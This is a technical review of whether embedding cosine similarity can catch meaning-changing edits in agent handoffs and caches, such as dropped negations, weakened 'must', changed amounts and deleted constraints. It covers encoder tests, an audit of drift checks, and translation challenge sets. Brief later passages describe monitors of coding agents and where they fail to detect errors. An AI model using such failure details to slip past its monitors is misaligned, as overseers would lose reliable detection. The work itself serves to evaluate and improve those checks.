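Two encoders with average scores of 81.07 and 81.12 on standard similarity benchmarks treated negation very differently, so a developer can't rely on those averages to choose an encoder for checking handoffs.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which adding "not" to a sentence changed its embedding less than adding "very well". The original was a long sentence about grants, which stated that more funding "may be available". With the SONAR encoder, changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98. The toy model gives 0.976 and 0.988, so the number of added words is enough to explain why "not" scored higher.

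In Cao's larger test, encoders scored a close paraphrase as more similar to the original sentence than a negation about 77% of the time. For looser pairs, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, encoders scored the first sentence as more similar to its own negation than to the second in 52% of cases. A rating of 0.8 means that only unimportant details differ, so a summary that correctly drops a few details could easily fall near the top of this range. An encoder may then score it as less similar to the original than a copy with the meaning reversed.

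### Newer and larger encoders

Cao also used a harder test called SemAntoNeg, in which an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. "The door is not closed" means roughly the same as "the door is open", although only one contains "not". Random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the accuracy after Cao reweighted the vectors using 200 training examples.

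| Encoder | Parameters | Plain cosine | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 110 million | 32.1% | 45.2% |
| e5-base-v2 | 109 million | 54.6% | 71.3% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 560 million | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 1.5 billion | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 7 billion | 58.5% | 71.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 7 billion | 81.8% | 87.4% |

The older all-mpnet-base-v2 does no better than guessing, and most of the newer encoders do much better. Size helps within a family of models but doesn't guarantee a good result. The two largest encoders, both built from language models, are 23 points apart, and the 560-million-parameter model beats one of them. Without reweighting, even the best encoder in the table picked a wrong candidate in 18% of cases. All of these encoders date from 2024 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

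Choosing among three candidates is also easier than checking a handoff, because the encoder only has to score the right candidate highest for that one sentence, while a detector has to apply the same threshold to every message.

Researchers have studied negation more than any other edit, and progress on it may not extend to the others. For example, the encoders that Ralev and colleagues retrained improved less on swapped roles than on negation. In a handoff, swapping roles could turn "Dana approves the agent's wording" into "the agent approves Dana's wording."

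### Training a score to notice negation

If training data causes much of the problem, more negated examples should help. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built a set of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated and half paraphrased by a model. They labelled the negated pairs 0 and the paraphrases 1, then mixed in 9,264 human-rated translations so that their models would still detect other errors.

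They used this data to train NegBLEURT, a version of the learned metric BLEURT, and NegMPNet, a version of the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet below). The next table shows how sensitive each score was to errors planted in translations. A higher number means the error lowered the score more.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
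| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Both models' scores became far more sensitive to negation and antonyms. They remained barely sensitive to replaced numbers, and NegMPNet's became less sensitive to replaced names. Such a score would make the refund copy without its "not" easier to detect, but the copy that raises the limit from $50 to $500 would probably still pass.

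The first two columns compare metrics built from different versions of BLEURT. BLEURT-20 is a standard version, but Anschütz and colleagues started NegBLEURT from a tiny test version, which may be why its scores hardly change when words are shuffled. The two MPNet columns compare the same encoder before and after training. That training lowered the encoder's average search score over 20 datasets from 43.1 to 36.1, a loss similar in kind to the one Ralev and colleagues measured.

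NegMPNet's gains also carried over poorly to a less familiar task. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) tested it on NevIR, which pairs two contrasting queries with two documents. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing scores 25%, while an encoder that ranks the same document first both times gets no credit. The original MPNet scored 8.1% and NegMPNet 18.1%, so each usually ranked the same document first for both queries.

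Truong and colleagues suspected that the training examples had been too uniform, since most earlier work just added "not" to the main verb. They had GPT-3.5 negate each of 31,000 sentences in four ways: with "not", with words like "no" and "never", with prefixes and suffixes like "un-" and "-less", and with a word of opposite meaning. GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, using words like "probably". Training then moved each original sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negations. The trained encoder, HedgeMPNet, scored 40.6% on NevIR, but its average search score fell to 35.8.

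In one example, MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". HedgeMPNet gave the same pairs 0.39 and 0.85.

This recipe has a serious drawback for handoffs because it trains the encoder to treat "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school". The list of hedging words includes "should", "may" and "might", so an encoder trained this way might well treat "You should preferably not email customers" as a close match for "You must not email customers". One of the study's benchmarks has the same bias, because it gives hedged pairs the highest similarity label. Truong and colleagues had good reasons for this choice, since a hedged statement is closer to the original than a denial is, but changing "must" to "should" in an instruction can change what the receiver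 does.

They also gave the NevIR task to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general language model, with the query and both documents in one prompt. It scored 74.0% without special training and 78.1% after training on their negated and hedged sentences. Llama 3 is far larger than MPNet, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of reading the texts together. It still suggests that a team worried about negation may gain more from using a model that reads both texts together than from retraining a small encoder.

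### Is the negation missing or hidden?

When a sentence and its negation have a high cosine similarity, their vectors may contain no usable trace of the negation, or they may contain one that hardly affects the similarity. A small trained classifier could recover the negation only in the second case.

With 200 training examples, Cao's reweighting raised the average accuracy of eight encoders on SemAntoNeg from 59.2% to 73.7%. Reweighting can only use what a vector already contains, so the encoders must have held information that plain cosine similarity used badly. Gains from retrained encoders like HedgeMPNet don't show this, because retraining may add information that the old vectors lacked.

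The same few vector positions do not seem to encode every kind of negation. When Cao learned the weights from simple negations and applied them to SemAntoNeg, average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. For MPNet, increasing the number of examples from 200 to 1,000 raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 45.7%. Either MPNet's vectors contain little more information about these negations, or extracting the rest requires a more flexible method than one fixed weight per position.

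Alshehri and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, the image-and-caption model. They subtracted the vector for "*X*" from the vector for "not *X*" for different objects, and the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. That would be unlikely if "not" had left only noise. Yet the original CLIP mostly got queries like "no umbrella" backwards, and five versions that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or sentence structure were right on such queries only 9% to 19% of the time. When software scored each image for the object and then reversed the ranking, the results were right 88.7% of the time, but this method doesn't require the vector to contain any trace of negation.

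*The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about models that place sounds and captions in one vector space, which it says fail to encode the difference between a sound's presence and its absence. When search queries also named an absent sound, as in "a dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech", the share of searches that ranked the right recording first fell across eight models, from 34.1% to 26.1% on one dataset and from 16.1% to 14.4% on another. The models also gave "a sound of cat meowing" and "no cat meowing sound" similar vectors, even in a recent encoder built on a large language model.

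Similar vectors are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the vectors would also be similar if the negation were recorded but hard to detect. Kuan and Lee also tried subtracting a fifth of the absent sound's vector from the query's vector. This improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions but barely helped search. Someone has to identify the absent sound before subtracting its vector, so the method doesn't show whether the original vector had recorded the "no".

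One example suggests that some numerical detail is lost, or nearly lost, in the vectors. Kersting and colleagues added slight random noise to SONAR vectors and used SONAR's decoder to turn them back into text. One original sentence gave a cost estimate of $29 million with a range of "$7.7 to $87 million". All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million, but none reproduced the range, and four gave it as $7.7 to $8.7 million. They ran this as a check that small changes to a vector preserve the meaning, and the general meaning did survive. A tenfold change in an amount, like the one from $50 to $500, may therefore move a vector very little. However, this is only one sentence, and the decoder could have introduced the errors.

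There is therefore fairly good evidence that embeddings contain hidden information about negation, at least in the stronger encoders, but too little evidence to judge whether they do for amounts. A developer who wants to keep using embeddings could train a small classifier on pairs of vectors and test it separately for each kind of change.

### What these pairs leave out

Most of the test sentences are short. Sentences in HEROS average about 14 words, and about half of Truong and colleagues' original sentences have fewer than 15. Small edits change a score less in longer texts, so these tests probably overstate how much such edits would change the score in a real handoff.

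The edits are also simpler than the losses that agents cause. Anschütz and colleagues negated many of their sentences with software rules that work only on verbs. Blagec and colleagues listed mismatched numbers as a third kind of contradiction but made no pairs of that kind. None of the negation studies deletes a whole condition from a long instruction, although Salle and colleagues found missing constraints in summaries of coding sessions. A metric could pass every negation test and still give a high score to a summary that omits Dana's approval.

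Faithful rewordings that share few words with the original are also often missing. The faithful versions in HEROS differ from the original by one word. Truong and colleagues discarded generated sentences that differed from the original by more than about ten words, partly to remove hedged versions that had dropped half the content. Cao and Anschütz and colleagues used freer paraphrases, but did not ensure that these shared as many words with the original as the negated sentences did. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) took the opposite approach to PAWS and looked for paraphrases that shared as few words as possible.

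PAWS kept a back-translation only if its word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. The faithful rewording of the refund instruction, "give the money back on all purchases below fifty dollars", falls far below that cutoff. So a metric could classify every pair in PAWS correctly and still flag this rewording as damaged.

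## An audit of similarity thresholds in agent software

The sentence-pair studies tested encoders, not products that rely on them. In August 2026, Frias audited the similarity checks in agent software, including one that a working system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction had kept its meaning.

### Checks that compare a cosine with a constant

Every check in the audit embeds two texts, computes their cosine similarity and compares it with a constant that a developer chose. A drift check flags a rewrite that scores too low against the original. A redundancy filter discards a document that scores too high against another. A semantic cache stores questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new question scores high enough against the stored question.

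| Component | Cosine threshold | Question it has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Drift check in a working agent system | 0.60 | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? |
| Answer evaluator in LlamaIndex | 0.80 | Is this answer correct? |
| Semantic cache in the style of GPTCache | 0.80 | Can this stored answer serve again? |
| Redundancy filter in LangChain | 0.95 | Does this document repeat another? |

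LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building software on language models, and GPTCache is an open-source cache. Frias also ran a keyword search that returned 36 possible checks. Of the 11 that Frias read, nine were real checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. One automatically merges two database entities at a threshold of 0.95, the same value used in the example in Mistral AI's *Semantic cache* documentation. Some of this spread is reasonable, because different encoders produce scores in different parts of the cosine scale.

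### What the drift check let through

The drift check flags only rewrites that score below 0.60, so it missed all 56 damaged rewrites, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. In the toy model, which treats an embedding as a sum of words, a score below 0.60 would require replacing more than 40% of the words, and hardly any damaging edits replace that many.

One of the originals was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a score of 0.9608, so the check passed an instruction to give the drug to participants who should not get it.

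A stricter threshold would not have helped much. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the range of the damaged rewrites' scores. Even when Frias chose the best threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58.

The texts came from two test sets. The first had 26 damaged and 5 faithful rewrites. A language model wrote the second, with 30 and 10, in a separate session that had no access to the first set or to the project's code. The AUROC for each type of edit compares the damaged rewrites of that type with the faithful ones:

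| Edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means every weakened instruction scored above every faithful rewrite. Each figure comes from only a handful of edits, so the exact values mean little, but in both sets the AUROC was much lower for weakened obligations and changed quantities than for negation. Negation, the edit researchers have studied most, was one of the less bad cases here. "Must" and "should" appear in similar contexts, as do two different doses, so an encoder may give them similar vectors. For the refund instruction, this would make the copies with a weakened "must" and a $500 limit the hardest to catch.

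The score was close to chance at detecting deleted constraints, because deleting a constraint lowered it about as much as a faithful rewording did.

### How word overlap distorts a test

Frias found that an ordinary test set produces this result even when the encoder reacts to meaning, so these results don't show that embeddings can't represent a reversal at all, as Frias had nearly concluded.

The reason is that a reversal keeps nearly all of the original's words while a free restatement replaces most of them, as in the refund copies. Jaccard similarity measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The refund copy without its "not" has a Jaccard similarity of 17/18, or 0.94, with the original, while the faithful rewording has 5/35, or 0.14. In Frias's material, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements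 about 0.06.

In a test set that pairs natural reversals with natural restatements, nearly all the damaged texts share many words with the original, while nearly all the faithful ones share few. Cosine similarity rises with word overlap, so the damaged texts score higher, and the test can't show whether the encoder's embeddings also reflect the reversal.

Suppose, for example, that an encoder's score is 0.50, plus 0.40 times the word overlap, minus 0.05 if the text reverses the meaning.

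| | Overlap 0.72 | Overlap 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.788 | 0.524 |
| Reversed | 0.738 | 0.474 |

This encoder lowers its score for every reversal. But the naive test gives an AUROC of 0 because it compares closely worded reversals, which score 0.738, with distantly worded restatements, which score 0.524. With the same scores, comparing texts with equal overlap gives an AUROC of 1.

### A test that separates wording from meaning

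Frias built a test set with all four combinations for each original text. Applied to the rule about email, "You must not email customers until Dana approves the wording", the design might look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | You must not email customers until Dana approves the text. (0.82) | Send buyers no email before Dana signs off on the text. (0.17) |
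| Damaged | You must not email customers after Dana approves the wording. (0.82) | Send buyers an email before Dana signs off on the text. (0.17) |

The numbers are Jaccard similarities with the original. The overlap is the same within each column, so comparing its rows shows whether a score responds to meaning. Reading across a row shows how strongly the score responds to wording.

The real set covered two tasks, telling whether two hypotheses agree or conflict and whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Each task had ten originals with four versions of each, for 80 pairs in total. In Frias's first set, written by hand, the two groups of texts that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520. For the final set, a language model generated the texts, and Frias matched their overlap for each original without running any encoder, so that no encoder's scores could influence the selection.

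Nine configurations of seven encoders then scored the pairs. With two tasks, that gives 18 results per comparison:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: close reversals against distant restatements | 0.000 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Meaning, at similar overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The naive comparison used a subset of the same pairs. Changing which texts were compared was enough to move the score from what looked perfectly backwards to somewhere between chance and fairly good. Every configuration could tell close wording from distant wording almost without error, which confirms that the test and the encoders were working properly. Frias had deliberately set the two levels of overlap far apart, and with smaller differences the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

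Encoders varied widely in how well they captured meaning. On closely worded pairs, where a detector is most needed, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, scored 0.90 and 0.895 for hypotheses and 0.79 and 0.82 for constraints. The encoder in the audited drift check, nomic-embed-text-v1.5, scored 0.535 and 0.440 over both levels of overlap, no better than guessing. The audited system shortens each vector to 256 numbers to save space, but the full vectors did about as badly, at 0.490 and 0.550.

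### What this changes about the negation studies

Frias argues that word overlap alone could explain why Blagec and colleagues found higher scores for negated sentences than for similar ones. Their result is still good evidence that cosine similarity ranks such pairs in the wrong order, but not that the encoders failed to detect the negation. The same doubt applies to Cao's comparisons of negations with freely worded paraphrases. The versions in HEROS all stay close to the original wording, and its results match the audit's finding that encoders differ widely in how they respond to negation.

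For a developer choosing a check, though, the naive comparison may be more realistic, because real messages don't have matched overlap. When Frias compared natural reversals with full restatements, the restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. At matched overlap, the reversal moved it further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encoder responds to the reversal, but in natural text the much larger effect of rewording hides this.

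How much this matters for handoffs depends on how the agent writes them. If the agent copies constraints almost word for word, faithful handoffs also have high overlap, and a good encoder might detect some of the damaged ones. The naive comparison applies if the agent paraphrases everything. Most agents probably both copy and paraphrase, even within a single summary.

### Why no single threshold works

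The invented encoder also shows how a single threshold can fail. Any threshold between 0.738 and 0.788 perfectly separates faithful from reversed texts when they are closely worded, but for distantly worded texts the threshold must lie between 0.474 and 0.524. A threshold of 0.76 catches both reversals but wrongly flags the distant restatement, while 0.50 passes both faithful texts but misses the close reversal. Both thresholds give a balanced accuracy of 0.75, even though the encoder scores each reversal below the faithful text with similar wording.

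With the real encoders, the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.264) between close and distant wording. Frias then tested five thresholds from shipped code and vendors' advice on all nine configurations and both tasks. Balanced accuracy over these 90 combinations ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in semantic caches, where adding a constraint to a question can change the answer but barely change the question's embedding.

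At its default threshold, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's filter is supposed to remove repetition, but in 20% to 90% of cases it dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. The developers' own tests could not have exposed these failures, because none of the four test suites that Frias examined included two texts with similar wording and opposite meaning.

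### Three repairs that failed

Frias committed in advance to the method and the criteria for success, then tried two obvious repairs. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best. The second fed both the cosine and the Jaccard similarity into a small statistical model, so that the check could allow for overlap. Frias set the parameters on the two-by-two set and tested the repairs on the two sets of rewrites from the drift-check audit. An earlier experiment had tried an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from or contradicts another.

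| Repair | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Guessing gives 0.5 in every row. The better encoder failed on both sets, as Frias had predicted, because it was still much more sensitive to wording than to meaning.

The combined check is more instructive because Frias had expected it to succeed. In the first set, the faithful rewrites had Jaccard similarities between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly lower than those of the damaged rewrites, which averaged about 0.65, so low overlap was a useful sign that a rewrite was faithful. In the separately written set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and overlap was little help in identifying damaged ones. A correction for overlap can work on new text only if the new author rewords things in a similar way,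 which another agent, or the same agent with another prompt, may not do.

A team that had tested only on its own examples would have seen 0.750 and might have released the check. Frias recommends testing on text that someone else wrote, including reversals of meaning that keep most of the original wording and faithful restatements that share few words with the original.

The entailment result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval on the new set ran from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could have been anywhere from slightly worse than guessing to moderately useful. Frias also tested only one entailment model, and gave it whole texts.

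### How far the audit reaches

The two-by-two set has only ten pairs in each cell, and most of the individual results are compatible with guessing. Even the best encoder's result of 0.90 has a confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. The data support the spread between encoders better than the exact rank of any one encoder. One language model wrote the pairs in the style of short commands about software and clinical trials, and one annotator labelled them. Results could differ for long summaries with many constraints. Frias audited one deployed system from end to end and ran the toolkit components on the project's own texts, not inside products.

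Frias also had language-model agents try to refute the main claims before publication, and two of the claims failed. One was that reversals move embeddings less than restatements do. This had held in all 180 cases but turned out to depend on overlap. The agents did not examine some other findings, such as the one about the developers' test suites, and no independent person has repeated the study.

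### Semantic caches as an independent test

Other teams have tested the same computation in semantic caches. A wrong cache hit, which returns the answer to a different question, corresponds to a damaged handoff that goes undetected.

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, built a cache for business questions at PayPal. They report that questions about the first quarter of 2024 and of 2025, or about revenue growth and revenue decline, often have a cosine similarity above 0.95. They tested 54 paraphrases of stored questions and 146 questions that needed a different answer, including 30 that reversed the original. All 146 scored above the cache's similarity threshold, while seven of the paraphrases scored below it, so cosine alone would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.44. The cache also compares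 the entities, the type of question, the polarity and the age of the answer. With these checks, it made no wrong hits and still recognised 47 paraphrases. Rathore and colleagues chose the questions to be hard for cosine, so the test shows that the failure is easy to produce but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary traffic.

A test in InfoQ used 1,000 banking questions, most of them ordinary variations on 100 common ones. At a threshold of 0.7, seven encoders returned wrong cached answers for between 19.3% and 99% of all questions. Tuning the threshold for each encoder, to values from 0.7 to 0.93, lowered that to between 13.4% and 27.2%. Filling the cache with good questions in advance and keeping vague ones out helped more, lowering the best encoder's rate to 3.8%. This works by making better matches available in the cache, so it wouldn't help a handoff detector, which compares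 only one original with one handoff.

Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make the accepted matches more reliable. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache on real chat questions and had a language model judge the cache hits. About 30% were mismatches at a threshold of 0.90, and about 34% at 0.95. We would expect this if many of the wrongly matched questions differ by only a word or two.

Low thresholds can be far worse. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, sampled cache hits at a cosine threshold of 0.55, a little below the audited drift check's 0.60. On two of their datasets, a model judged that only 2.1% to 3.9% of the stored answers also answered the new question. The judge was a small model with strict instructions, and the threshold was deliberately permissive. With a second encoder, the same threshold accepted every question, because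 even random pairs had average cosines between 0.69 and 0.76.

In the largest of these tests, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026, *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*) ran nine encoders, including the one from the drift check, on 74,265 pairs. They calculated what share of cache hits would be correct at each threshold and averaged this over all possible hit rates. The best encoder, which they had trained for caching, averaged 0.445. The drift check's encoder averaged 0.373, and a perfect ranking would have averaged about 0.81. They counted a hit as correct only if it found one particular stored question, so another equally good match would count as an error, and the true figures may be somewhat higher.

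In one small test, by contrast, similarity scores did separate changed questions from paraphrases. Ivanov, in *I Tested 28 Query Pairs to See if Semantic Caches Actually Lie*, swapped the names of three databases in 24 short questions, expecting the scores to stay above 0.95. None exceeded 0.74, while four paraphrases scored between 0.81 and 0.91, so any threshold between 0.74 and 0.81 would have separated the two groups. The low scores are partly due to the questions' length. "Does Dragonfly support WAIT?" has four words, and changing one of them lowers the cosine to 0.75 in the toy model. The product name is also the main topic of such a question, and encoders represent the main topic best. Ivanov tested one encoder and no negations, so the result is encouraging for detecting changed names in short texts but provides little evidence about detecting a changed negation in long ones.

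### Cosine inside agent loops

Agents also use cosine similarity to decide when to stop revising. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), one agent wrote an answer and another criticised it for up to six rounds. The loop stopped early once the cosine distance between consecutive drafts (one minus their similarity) had stayed below 0.06 for two rounds. On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with almost the same average quality (a difference of −0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1).

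Cosine suits this job better, because the question is mainly whether the text is still changing. But the saving doesn't show that the score detected a finished answer, because always stopping after three rounds saved 53% at the same quality, and keeping the first draft saved 86% with slightly higher quality. Choosing the best draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115, but Shrivastava found no signal available during the run, including cosine, that could identify which draft that was.

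Such a stopping rule can also treat an important correction as no change. In the drift-check audit, "withhold" and "administer" were only 0.039 apart. The two systems use different encoders, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but a late revision that fixes one crucial word could easily fall under the limit. *AstroReview* (2025), a system in which agents review and revise telescope proposals, counts a revision as insubstantial when its cosine similarity to the previous draft exceeds 0.90. It also checks whether the proposal's review score has stopped improving, because either signal alone might end the loop too soon.

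Detecting drift in coding agents is a harder task. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each user prompt with short descriptions of good practice and of known mistakes, and raises an alert when the prompt is too similar to the mistakes. It achieved an AUROC of 0.83 on real coding sessions labelled by a language model. This is a respectable result for cosine similarity, but the monitor recognises kinds of situation that someone has described beforehand and doesn't check whether a particular constraint has been lost.

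When the descriptions were maxims like "verify before claiming done", the AUROC on an artificial test set was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person sentences about concrete tasks raised it to 0.79. Wang attributes the gain to grammatical form, but the new sentences also name specific actions, such as checking a live web address, which may explain part of the gain.

Monitors that don't use cosine similarity may also have to be recalibrated when the language model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests monitors that learn an agent's normal activity from records such as its tool results. One monitor's AUROC fell to 0.527 when it was moved from one language model to another, and rose to 0.885 when it was recalibrated on the new model. These monitors could not detect a wrong number in a correct format however they were calibrated, because that requires a trusted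 value to compare the number with.

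## Translation tests with planted errors

The similarity checks in agent software failed because they give high scores for shared words. A translation has to keep a sentence's meaning while replacing nearly all of its words, so translation researchers have long needed metrics that allow new wording but penalise small changes in meaning. Many of them test their metrics at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where some teams submit metrics and others submit texts meant to fool them. These tests have produced a much longer record of how metrics respond to omissions, wrong numbers and wrong names than exists for agent handoffs.

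### How a challenge set works

Each example in a typical challenge set has a source sentence, a trusted reference translation and two candidate translations, one of which contains a known error. A metric scores both candidates, and researchers count how often the good one scores higher. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 such examples, covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error.

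If a metric gets *c* pairs right and *d* pairs wrong, with ties counted as wrong, its result is

$$\tau = \frac{c - d}{c + d}.$$

The share of pairs it gets right is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means 75%.

Amrhein and colleagues created omissions by having software delete a phrase from the source sentence and translate both the full and shortened versions. They kept a pair only if deleting words from the longer translation produced the shorter one. They created wrong numbers and names by changing digits or letters, or by replacing a whole number or name, for example "Madonna" with "Garza" in a list of musicians. They also changed modal verbs, for example from a freedom that "might" end to one that "will" end. They excluded "may" in the sense of permission, the sense that matters most in an instruction.

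Other sets are smaller or cover fewer languages. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) compares ACES with several of them. DEMETR (Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) has 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of edit graded as minor, major or critical. People checked every example, while ACES relies partly on automatic checks. As with ACES, the metrics' performance on DEMETR varied widely between kinds of error, and often no metric was clearly best. SMAUG, by Alves and colleagues, has fewer than 1,000 examples and covers five kinds of critical error in translations between English and Portuguese and from Spanish into English.

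### Omissions, additions, numbers and names

Moghe and colleagues used ACES to test 47 metrics submitted to WMT in 2022 and 2023. For several of the 2023 metrics, the table gives the share of pairs each got right, calculated from its τ value. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF counts the shared character sequences. XCOMET is a later metric in the COMET family that also marks errors, and GEMBA-MQM prompts a GPT model to list errors.

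| Metric | Omission | Addition | Wrong number, name, date or unit | Antonyms and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71% | 87% | 29% | 12% |
| chrF | 89% | 82% | 43% | 35% |
| BERTScore | 88% | 94% | 47% | 52% |
| COMET-22 | 91% | 65% | 56% | 69% |
| COMETKiwi | 96% | 77% | 73% | 79% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 89% | 66% | 78% | 85% |
| MetricX-23-c | 90% | 49% | 88% | 89% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 64% | 52% | 65% | 63% |
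| Random scores | 44% | 44% | 44% | 38% |

Random scores fall below 50%, probably because ties count as wrong. The column for wrong numbers also includes nonsense words.

Nearly every metric did well on omissions, including chrF, which compares only character sequences, not meaning. In these pairs, the damaged translation is the good one with a phrase removed, and the reference contains the missing words. This suggests that metrics might also catch the refund copy that lacks its second sentence. But a metric that penalises every missing phrase, which is safe for translations, would also penalise the many omissions that are appropriate in a handoff.

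Additions produced almost the opposite ranking. BERTScore got 94% of these pairs right, and MetricX-23-c did no better than chance. In these examples, the good translation comes from a sentence with a phrase cut out. The uncut version may read more naturally, which a metric trained on human ratings would reward. A team that chose MetricX because it catches number errors well would therefore need another check for invented permissions.

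Numbers and names separate the metrics most clearly. In 2021, WMT's organisers had changed numbers in otherwise good translations, and most neural metrics had noticed. Amrhein and colleagues considered this test too easy and made it harder in three steps. Applied to the refund instruction, with the original as the reference, the steps would look like this:

| Level | Good candidate | Damaged candidate |
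|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rewording with $50 | The same rewording with $500 |
| 2 | A light rewording with $50 | The original with $500 |
| 3 | A free rewording with $50 | The original with $500 |

The third level is the comparison that Frias called naive. Metrics that use a reference got worse much faster from level to level than metrics that see only the source and the translation. A set built from PAWS pairs gave a similar result, with metrics that use a reference getting about 53% of the pairs right on average, compared with about 62% for metrics without one.

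Metrics that use a reference were also sensitive to its wording when real errors were corrected. Amrhein and colleagues replaced a word that a translation system had made up with either the reference's own word or a synonym. With the synonym, the share of pairs these metrics judged correctly was about 11 percentage points lower, while metrics that don't use a reference did slightly better.

A developer can't gain this advantage for handoffs by leaving the reference slot empty and putting the original instruction in the source slot. In translation, the source is in another language, so a damaged text can't score well by copying it. A handoff is usually in the same language as the original instruction and can share nearly all its words. ACES includes a similar case, where the damaged candidate is the source sentence left untranslated. Some reference-free metrics almost always scored that copy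 above the real translation.

Amrhein and Sennrich had already reported in 2022 that COMET was weak on numbers and names. An older version, COMET-20, got only 51% of the ACES pairs in this group right. The best MetricX models did far better, but they are also much larger than COMET, so size may explain their results as much as training does.

Negation is harder to judge from these results, because ACES has no separate category for a removed "not". The closest is the last column of the table, which includes pairs such as "I loathed every bit of school" and "I loved every bit of school", where the reference has "hated". BLEU is almost bound to fail on such pairs, because it scores word overlap and both candidates change one word. The largest learned metrics did well, but the column also covers tests of common sense, and a verb with the opposite meaning is more conspicuous than a missing "not".

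GEMBA-MQM's poor result is the most dated in the table. An earlier version, GEMBA-DA, was prompted for a number from 0 to 100 but gave only seven different scores across all of ACES, so it produced many ties. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that at WMT26 all evaluators based on large language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and XCOMET at predicting human scores.

### Finding the words that are wrong

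No one can tell from a lower score what to fix, so Moghe and colleagues marked the position of the error in every ACES example and called the result SPAN-ACES. When two people marked the same sample, they agreed exactly on 113 of 146 errors.

Automatic methods did much worse. Moghe and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of marked passages that were right with the share of real errors found. They counted only exact matches, a strict rule that gives no credit to a method that marks "$500 in" instead of "$500". The best method, which used COMET-22's token vectors to compare each translated word with the words in the source and the reference, scored 26.9 out of 100. XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM, which other researchers had designed to mark errors, scored 10.6 and 8.7.

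Omissions were especially hard for these methods. Moghe and colleagues also treated the candidate with fewer marked passages as the better one, and by that rule the COMET-22 method got only about 12% of the omission pairs right. An omission leaves no wrong words to mark, and the shorter text has fewer words to mark by mistake, so the damaged candidate tends to have fewer marks. COMET-22's overall score had detected most omissions. A handoff checker that only highlights suspicious words would have the same problem when a prohibition is left out.

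### Tests from 2025 and 2026

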